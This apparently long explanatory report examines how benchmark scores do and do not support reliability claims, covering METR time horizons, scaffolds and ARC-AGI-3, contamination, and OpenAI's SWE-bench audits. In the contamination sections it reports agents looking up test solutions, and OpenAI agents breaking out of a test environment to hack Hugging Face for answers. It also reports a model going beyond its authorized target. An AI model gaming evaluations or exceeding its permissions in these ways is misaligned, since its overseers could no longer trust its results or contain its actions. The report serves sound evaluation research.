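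Reweighting assumes that accuracy on each kind of task is the same in use as on the test. If "hard" claims in use are harder than the test's "hard" claims, the estimate will be too high. The operator can check this by testing the system on a few dozen real claims of each kind.

The method fails for kinds of task that the test leaves out, because the system's accuracy on them is unknown. Suppose 10% of real claims have handwritten receipts, which the benchmark omitted, and the rest are 40% easy and 60% hard. System F's accuracy on the rest is 81.6%, which contributes 73.4 percentage points to the total. The handwritten claims could add from 0 to 10 points, so overall accuracy lies between 73.4% and 83.4%. Testing more items of the kinds already covered would not narrow that range. The operator has to test handwritten receipts or send them to a clerk.

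### A review of 445 benchmarks

Benchmark papers often lack the information an operator needs to match a test to a job. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced them to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new language model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the experts recorded what its authors wanted to measure, how they chose and scored the items, and how they supported their conclusions.

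About 22% of the papers did not define the ability their benchmark was meant to measure. Among those that did, 48% used a disputed definition, such as one for "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks included complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only artificial ones. Convenience sampling was the only method for 12.3% of benchmarks and part of the method for another 27.0%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

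These percentages depend on the experts' judgment. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without presenting them at a conference, so the percentages may not be typical of the tests in product announcements.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, a generally valid test of how well a model solves such problems. Its creators also recommend it for studying "informal reasoning ability", which is a broader claim. But a model can reason soundly and still fail a problem because it misreads the text or makes an arithmetic error. In that case, the score would have weak construct validity as a measure of reasoning.

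A test can also measure the right ability on tasks that differ from the ones a reliability claim covers. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other tasks, people and settings. GSM8K might measure arithmetic perfectly and still be a poor guide to arithmetic on expense claims, where the numbers are spread across several receipts and currencies.

### Task length and the time horizon

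Task length has a large effect on success, and an average over tasks of different lengths hides it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results by length instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, and its 80% time horizon is the length it has an 80% chance of completing. Length means the time a human expert takes. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than the expert.

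METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable times. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *b* describes how steeply success falls with length, the curve is

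**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)**

For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Those two values imply that *b* is about 0.81, which gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's chance of success |
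|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

On a test with equal numbers of 5-minute and 8-hour tasks, GPT-5 would score about 60%. With nine short tasks for every long one, it would score about 87%.

A task's length only partly explains how hard it is for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator with a two-hour task therefore can't assume that a failed attempt is worth repeating.

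Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks. In May, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

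*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably for METR's usual success rate of 50%.

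### How far a time horizon supports a reliability claim

Few employers would rely on a worker who fails half the time, so the 80% horizon is closer to what an operator needs. For GPT-5 it was less than a fifth of the 50% horizon. But METR doesn't measure the two independently. One of the method's main authors explains in a list of its limitations (METR, 2026) that a single curve has to fit tasks of every length. If a new model improves on the longest tasks, the curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model has not become worse at anything.

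Many jobs need a success rate of 99% or more, but METR reports no horizon for rates that high. Extending GPT-5's curve that far would give a horizon of about half a minute, but nobody should trust the curve there. The METR author estimates that measuring the horizon properly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

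The values also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast AI systems are improving than of the longest task that an operator can safely hand over.

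Equal growth in the time horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. For the AI systems, difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

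METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work because they come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations, and have results that a program can check. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of using only automatic checks.

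Most of the tasks also come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons in mathematics were similar, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. In some collections of tasks, the time a task takes a human may not predict a model's success at all. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and a model's success rate.

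METR (2026) wrote that expanding its set of tasks in January 2026 showed how important it was to define the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. Until someone defines that distribution, there is no correct way to weight the tasks, and two sensible weightings can give different time horizons for the same model.

### Comparing benchmarks with real work

The most direct way to find out whether a score predicts performance at work is to measure both. Psychologists call the strength of the relation between the score and the performance predictive validity. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* examined how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did worse on tasks that employees gave them than on METR's original tasks, which were easier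 and more verifiable.

Agents' success at OpenAI also varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A team that delegated nine training checks for every inference task would see a success rate of about 74%, while a team that delegated nine inference tasks for every training check would see about 30%.

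In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates of what METR's tests would show for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

The comparison suggests that METR's horizons don't carry over to these companies' work, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from a general index of benchmark scores. Critics also pointed out that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible, which could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks that employees delegate were impossible for any worker, an agent that did all the others perfectly would succeed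 on exactly 80%. With slightly more impossible tasks, its 80% horizon would be zero.

Benchmarks with automatic grading may overstate AI systems' abilities because they consist mostly of tasks that developers can train on. Developers can use any task with an automatic check to train a model by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautions that other kinds of work may not have seen the same acceleration.

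Other differences make a model look worse on a benchmark than it does in use. Benchmark designers may choose tasks just beyond what current models can do, as METR mostly does. METR's tasks also involve no interaction with a person, while in use an employee can answer an agent's question or correct it halfway through.

Open-world evaluations avoid some of these problems by giving a system open-ended tasks under realistic conditions and having people judge the results. METR's November update included such tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR did rate newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton study of agents, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended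 tasks. He said that understanding their abilities would take much more work.

An evaluation like this can show that a system is able to do a job, or reveal a weakness that automatic grading would miss. It is less suited to estimating an error rate, because evaluators can usually afford only a few long tasks and expert judges, and the judges may disagree about what counts as a success.

### What correlation between benchmarks shows

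A defender of benchmarks could reply that the choice of tasks matters less than it seems, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If most of the scores reflect a general ability, a model that leads on many benchmarks will probably lead on a company's own tasks too, even if none of the benchmarks resembles them. Epoch AI relies on this correlation to combine many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index.

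This is a good argument for using benchmarks to choose between models, but it does not give their error rates. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, whatever their size. Consider three invented models:

| | Error rate on the benchmark | Error rate at work |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 12% |
| Model 2 | 4% | 24% |
| Model 3 | 8% | 48% |

Although the two columns correlate perfectly, an operator who took Model 1's benchmark result as its error rate at work would expect 200 errors in 10,000 tasks and get 1,200. To convert scores into error rates at work, the operator has to measure some models there first. If Models 2 and 3 had error rates of 24% and 48% at work, the operator could reasonably estimate 12% for Model 1, unless its developer had trained it specifically for the benchmark.

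Scores on two tests may also correlate strongly across many models but only weakly among the best. If the data include models from 2020 and 2026, almost any two tests will rank the later models higher, but they may rank two leading models differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. On a saturated benchmark, the top models' scores are so close that differences in prompts or chance could account for their order.

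Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Capabilities Index, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

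## Whether the tested system is the deployed system

Even a benchmark built from a company's own tasks measures only the system tested, which is a model with a particular scaffold and settings. People may use the same model but change either. Suppose a vendor tests the expense assistant with a currency converter and a high reasoning setting, runs every question three times and keeps the best answer. The assistant scores 95%. A customer then installs it without the converter, on a lower reasoning setting and with one attempt per question. If its accuracy falls to 88%, its error rate more than doubles, from 5% to 12%, even though the model is the same.

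### Settings that affect a score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is a guide for outside evaluators from a group of nine countries and the European Union. It covers most of the settings that an evaluator needs to disclose:

| Setting | What to disclose | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Software version, prompts, what the model keeps from earlier steps | A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to start again |
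| Tools | Which tools, and whether the internet was on | A tool can do work that the model does badly |
| Reasoning effort | The level, and any limit on time or cost | More reasoning usually helps, but not on every task |
| Attempts | How many, and how the evaluator combined them | Keeping the best attempt raises the score |
| Sampling | Temperature (the degree of randomness) and similar settings | Answers vary more or less between runs |
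| Safeguards | On or off, and any attempt to bypass them | They block harmful actions but can also block legitimate ones |
| Provider | Who ran the model, with what memory and numerical precision | A compressed or misconfigured copy may do worse |
| Version | The exact name and date | Any ability may improve or decline |

Two evaluators who choose identical settings can still get different results. Even at a temperature of zero, for example, a model's answers can differ between runs because of how a provider's servers group requests.

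The deployed system also includes permissions and payment limits, but these mainly affect containment, not the score.

### ARC-AGI-3 in different scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much a scaffold can change a score. It consists of simple games on a grid of colored squares, with no stated rules or goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. The score is therefore not a success rate, and subtracting it from 100% does not give an error rate.

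OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July 2026 on the games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished for testing leading models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

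OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarizes old material instead of deleting it. It uses both settings in its own products. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

Zeng and colleagues then raised the score much further with Schema, a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. None of these changes altered the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training:

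| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| With retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

Part of the last increase may come from extra attempts. If a game scored below 80, the team ran it again at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. This raises the average even if the higher effort does not improve performance. Suppose a system is equally likely to score 40 or 90 on each run. Its average is 65, but with one rerun after a low score it becomes 77.5. The rule also requires knowing the score, and an employee who asks about a hotel allowance has no score for the answer.

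ARC Prize now reports results from two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. According to its testing policy, the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer designed for long conversations, such as retained reasoning and compaction. Neither harness gives the model extra tools by default.

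Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Two competitors had gaps of different sizes:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one figure per model. It is presumably a Provider Adapter result, because the other two models' figures in that list are. Claude leads in one column and GPT-6.2 Astra in the other.

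The 100% score shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can play these games as efficiently as the human baseline when it has its developer's memory features. That score is also the better guide for a programmer who plans to use those features. The 70.3% score can be used to compare models under one minimal interface, and it is the better guide for someone whose software discards the model's reasoning between steps. Neither score measures how often the model would make a mistake on expense claims.

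### How the settings interact

The effect of one setting can depend on another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
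| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. The Standard run also cost less at the maximum level (about $26,000) than with no reasoning (almost $50,000).

ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run instead of an average, so the small differences in the right-hand column could be due to chance. The headline result of 99.9% was also the highest of six runs at different settings. Picking the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate performance, although the lowest was still 96.7%.

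OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. The objection is fair, but the headline goes too far, because GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness, and that gain can't be due to the Provider Adapter. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in ARC Prize's list gives a gain of 92 points, which is too much because the two scores come from different harnesses.

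A good scaffold can also make a weaker model look better than a stronger one. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a coding agent built on an open-weight Qwen model that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, running on one graphics card without internet access. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but the agent could write and save scripts while it played, and the two systems did not play the same games. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any one component. The team removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at low precision to fit it on the card, so the score does not describe the Qwen model that other people can download.

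### Separating models, scaffolds and tasks

Scaffolds affect comparisons between models because a scaffold can help or hinder some models more than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They used generalizability theory, a method for dividing the variation in scores by its source, which Cronbach and others set out in 1972. "Reliability" in their title means how far a ranking would stay the same with other tasks or scaffolds.

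Their main data were 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks, including GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. The attempts involved 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with each reasoning level of a model counted as a separate model. The analysis estimates four amounts of variation:

- *V*(model) comes from lasting differences between models.
- *V*(task) comes from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks.
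- *V*(scaffold) comes from models being unusually good or bad in particular scaffolds.
- *V*(rest) is everything else, including chance.

With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the repeatability of a ranking of models is

***V*(model) ÷ [*V*(model) + *V*(task) ÷ *t* + *V*(scaffold) ÷ *s* + *V*(rest) ÷ (*t* × *s*)]**

The result is between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out tasks that are equally hard for every model and scaffolds that help every model equally, since neither changes the order. Adding tasks reduces the second and fourth terms in the square brackets but not the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four variations are 1, 2, 1 and 3.3:

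| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 0.85 |

An evaluator who can afford 400 runs per model learns much more about the models from eight scaffolds than from 200 tasks.

The real data follow this pattern. For rankings of models, repeatability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across the nine benchmarks. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test that already has 300 tasks, repeatability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

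In the same runs, rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had a repeatability between 0.935 and 0.994. This is higher than for rankings of models alone because a difference between scaffolds is a real difference between systems, but noise when comparing models. A company choosing between finished products can therefore trust such a leaderboard more than a researcher who wants to know which model is better can.

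The figures for individual benchmarks are uncertain, because most of the nine had only two scaffolds and none had more than three. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models match between two scaffolds. The lowest estimate was 0.151, again on Online-Mind2Web, but its 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

Scaffolds also affected which tasks a system solved, probably more than models did (estimated probability 84%). Neither had a clearly larger effect on the overall score. An operator who changes the scaffold may therefore see the same score but get errors on different tasks. If a clerk had been handling the tasks the assistant was known to get wrong, the company would need to identify those tasks again.

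Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading tasks over several benchmarks to rank models on varied work. They project that, with the same number of tasks, repeatability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Their adjusted ranking also matched results on four benchmarks they had left out better than a simple average of scores did, although three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models.

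A repeatable ranking does not guarantee repeatable scores. When the team repeated the analysis for scores instead of rankings, repeatability was substantially lower on every benchmark. Reliability claims must be based on the scores because they depend on the size of the error rate.

### Which setup to test

*Capability elicitation* means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities. Evaluators disagree about how much of it is fair. The Network says evaluators should always grade every model the same way, but should choose how to obtain the answers based on the purpose of the test.

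Evidence for a claim about what a model could do should come from the best setup anyone has found. This matters most for dangerous abilities, which a poor prompt or a scaffold that loses earlier information can hide. A high score proves that the model has the ability, but a low one may mean only that nobody has found the right setup. In July, an evaluator might have concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% that the model could not learn unfamiliar games, and Schema's results would then have refuted that conclusion.

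To support a claim about how a product behaves, the evaluator needs to test it with the product's own setup, even if a better one exists. The Network wants the prompts, interaction style and task difficulty to resemble actual use as closely as is practical. A score from the best setup shows what the product might achieve after more engineering, but current users encounter the errors of the existing version.

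The choice of test settings is most disputed when scores are used to compare models. ARC Prize told The Decoder that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, because its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available. On this view, removing that reasoning puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, even if every other model loses its earlier reasoning too.

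OpenAI is right that identical settings are not necessarily neutral. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 17 points lower with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter, and Gemini 4 Argon scored about 48 points lower. Claude's drop may be smaller because it is better at keeping useful notes, or because the Standard harness happens to suit the way Anthropic trains its models. The scores fit both explanations. But if each developer supplies its own setup, the benchmark compares systems rather than models. ARC Prize is sensible to publish both figures, provided that people who quote one also name the harness.

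Most buyers need a third comparison. A company that plans to put a model into its expense software should test the candidate models in that software and make a reasonable effort to adapt the prompts to each.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. If an evaluator tries 30 prompts on the same 400 questions and reports the best result, part of the improvement will be luck with those questions. The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with a handful of items, tuning on 70–80% and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score. With 400 expense questions, that leaves only about 80 to 120 for the final score. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator who needs a precise error rate would do better to tune on fewer questions or write more questions.

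The guide mainly covers question-and-answer tests and leaves problems specific to agents to other documents, though it says much of its advice applies to agents too.

### Safeguards and developer interfaces

Many evaluators test models through a developer interface, which lets a program send thousands of questions. The public product may add its own instructions, search tool and safeguards, so the two can give different answers even when they use the same model.

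Safeguards can greatly change a result. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's product safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48% is useful evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the rate customers would see with the safeguards on. The comparison shows an improvement in the model itself only if OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra without those safeguards.

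Safeguards can also lower a score by making a model refuse harmless requests, as happened with Claude Opus 5.5 in Humanity's First Exam. Testing a product without them may therefore make it look more dangerous or more useful than it is.

When a company objects that a test bypassed its safeguards, the tester can repeat a random sample of the questions in the public product. Suppose a chatbot answered 60 of 300 questions wrong through the developer interface. If it also gets about 20 of 100 wrong on the public website, missing safeguards probably don't explain the errors. If it gets only 5 of the 100 wrong, the result supports the company's objection, though the original result still applies to businesses that build on the developer interface without adding safeguards.

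### Updates and the life of a score

A score can become out of date when the developer changes the model. ARC Prize's list has two entries for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The September version scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles. The October version, marked "1017", scored 78.1%, an error rate about a fifth lower. Without the date in the name, a reader could not tell which version a published score described.

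New versions also appear quickly. The same list has results for GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 in September and GPT-6.2 in November. A careful study that takes three months may describe a model that most users have already stopped using.

New models often have better average scores but can still be worse at some kinds of task, so an old score isn't a safe minimum. GPT-6.2 Astra did better on ARC-AGI-3 than GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses, but *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found it poor at working out what users want, a problem that had seemed to be over. Most of the user reactions collected there were negative. These are impressions, not measurements, but they concern an ability that an expense assistant needs and a puzzle game doesn't test.

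Developers and providers can also change a system without changing its name. A provider may switch to lower numerical precision, reduce how much text the model can take in, or introduce a software bug. The Network warns that such changes are hard to detect from overall results. It advises evaluators to first run a small set of questions, check that the results roughly match published ones, and investigate any large difference.

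An operator can use the same method after deployment by running a fixed set of its own questions every week and whenever the vendor announces a change. It helps to compare individual answers as well as totals. If the assistant gets 95 of 100 questions right both before and after an update, but the five it now gets wrong are ones it used to get right, something may have changed that the score does not show. Since answers also vary by chance, the operator should run each question several times before drawing that conclusion.

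If a provider offers dated versions of a model, the operator can stay on one until it has tested the next. The model then stays the same, but the provider's servers and the world can still change. If the tax authority raises the mileage allowance in January, an unchanged assistant may start giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right, and a test with last year's answer key would still mark them correct.

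## Leaked test items, faulty answer keys and gamed graders

A mark of "correct" or "wrong" can be misleading about what a system can do for several reasons. The answer key may be outdated or may have been wrong from the start. A model may have seen the questions before the test, or an agent may satisfy the grader without doing the task. Leaks and gaming raise a score, while a faulty key can raise or lower it.

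### How test items leak

Contamination is a model's exposure to test items or their solutions before the test. It often happens through training data, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include published benchmarks, the websites their items came from and discussions of the answers. Some benchmark designers add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark's files and leave them out of the training data. The string doesn't help if somebody copies a question to another site without it.

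Near copies of test questions are harder to remove than exact copies. If the training data contains a question about a €140 hotel bill in Lyon and the test has the same question about Lille, a search for identical text will miss the match.

Suppose 200 of the 400 expense questions leaked, and the assistant answers all of those and 90% of the others correctly. It scores (200 + 180) ÷ 400 = 95%. Its error rate on unseen questions is 10%, twice the 5% implied by its score.

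An agent can also look up the answers during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination and found examples in its own test records in 2025. On Cybench, a set of challenges from past hacking competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved three with the help of solutions posted online. On a programming test, OpenAI's o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the software it was supposed to fix and read how somebody else had fixed it. Turning off the internet does not always prevent this. CAISI had accidentally left one Cybench solution in a configuration file, where agents found it.

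*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a task's answer in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, but did not use it. By contrast, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in search of the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

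### Checks for contamination

Evaluators have several ways to look for leaks, and each can miss some of them:

| Check | Sign of contamination | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to reproduce an item or its solution | It gives details that it could only have seen before | Exposure that helps the model but that it can't recite |
| Write fresh items | A lower score on the new items | New items that closely resemble leaked ones |
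| Rewrite old items with other names and numbers | A lower score on the rewritten items | A memorized method that still works after the changes |
| Compare items from before and after the end of the training data | A lower score on the later items | Answers that an agent looks up during the test |
| Keep a private test set | A lower score on the private items than on public ones | Leaks from earlier tests of other models |

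A lower score on new items can also mean that the new items are harder. An evaluator can separate difficulty from contamination by testing an older model whose training ended before either set of items existed. Suppose a new model scores 95% on the old items and 88% on the new ones, while the older model scores 80% and 79%. Difficulty then probably explains about one point of the new model's drop, and contamination may explain the other six.

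Comparing results by problem date showed that GPT-4 failed on recent Codeforces problems, but the model could not search for solutions in that test. CAISI points out that an agent with internet access can find solutions online, a form of contamination that can occur even when the items are newer than the model. The evaluator then has to block the relevant sites or read the agent's logs.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

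SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. After the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

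The auditors took 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

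The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Those problems probably have fewer tests that reject correct fixes, since o3 usually solved them. They may still have tests that accept bad fixes, which an audit of failures would not find.

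OpenAI also checked for contamination. For each problem, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce memorized details. All three reproduced the reference fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini did so in one case when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the reference fix and could have given it away, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

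This shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not how many, or how much that raised their scores. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. The model may have guessed a few of the unstated requirements, but in one case its reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the feature the tests checked for.

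### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Its check for memorization had found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete reference fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI carried out a second audit.

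An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 public tasks, so unlike the 59.4% in the first audit, they describe the whole public set. They could still be too low, because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks the filter passed. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

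If every broken task were impossible, no model could score more than about 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen it in training. The score therefore includes undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures, and the total doesn't show how far they cancel out.

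### Why the key has to be better than the system

Let *a* be a system's true accuracy, *r* the share of correct answers that the key rejects, and *w* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

**score = *a* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*) × *w***

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system answers 9,900 of 10,000 questions correctly, but a faulty answer key rejects 3% of those correct answers, or 297. The key also rejects all 100 wrong answers, so the system scores 96.03% instead of 99%. About three quarters of its 397 apparent errors are errors in the key.

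The better the system, the larger the key's share becomes:

| True accuracy | Score | Apparent error rate | Share of apparent errors due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.3% | 12.7% | 21% |
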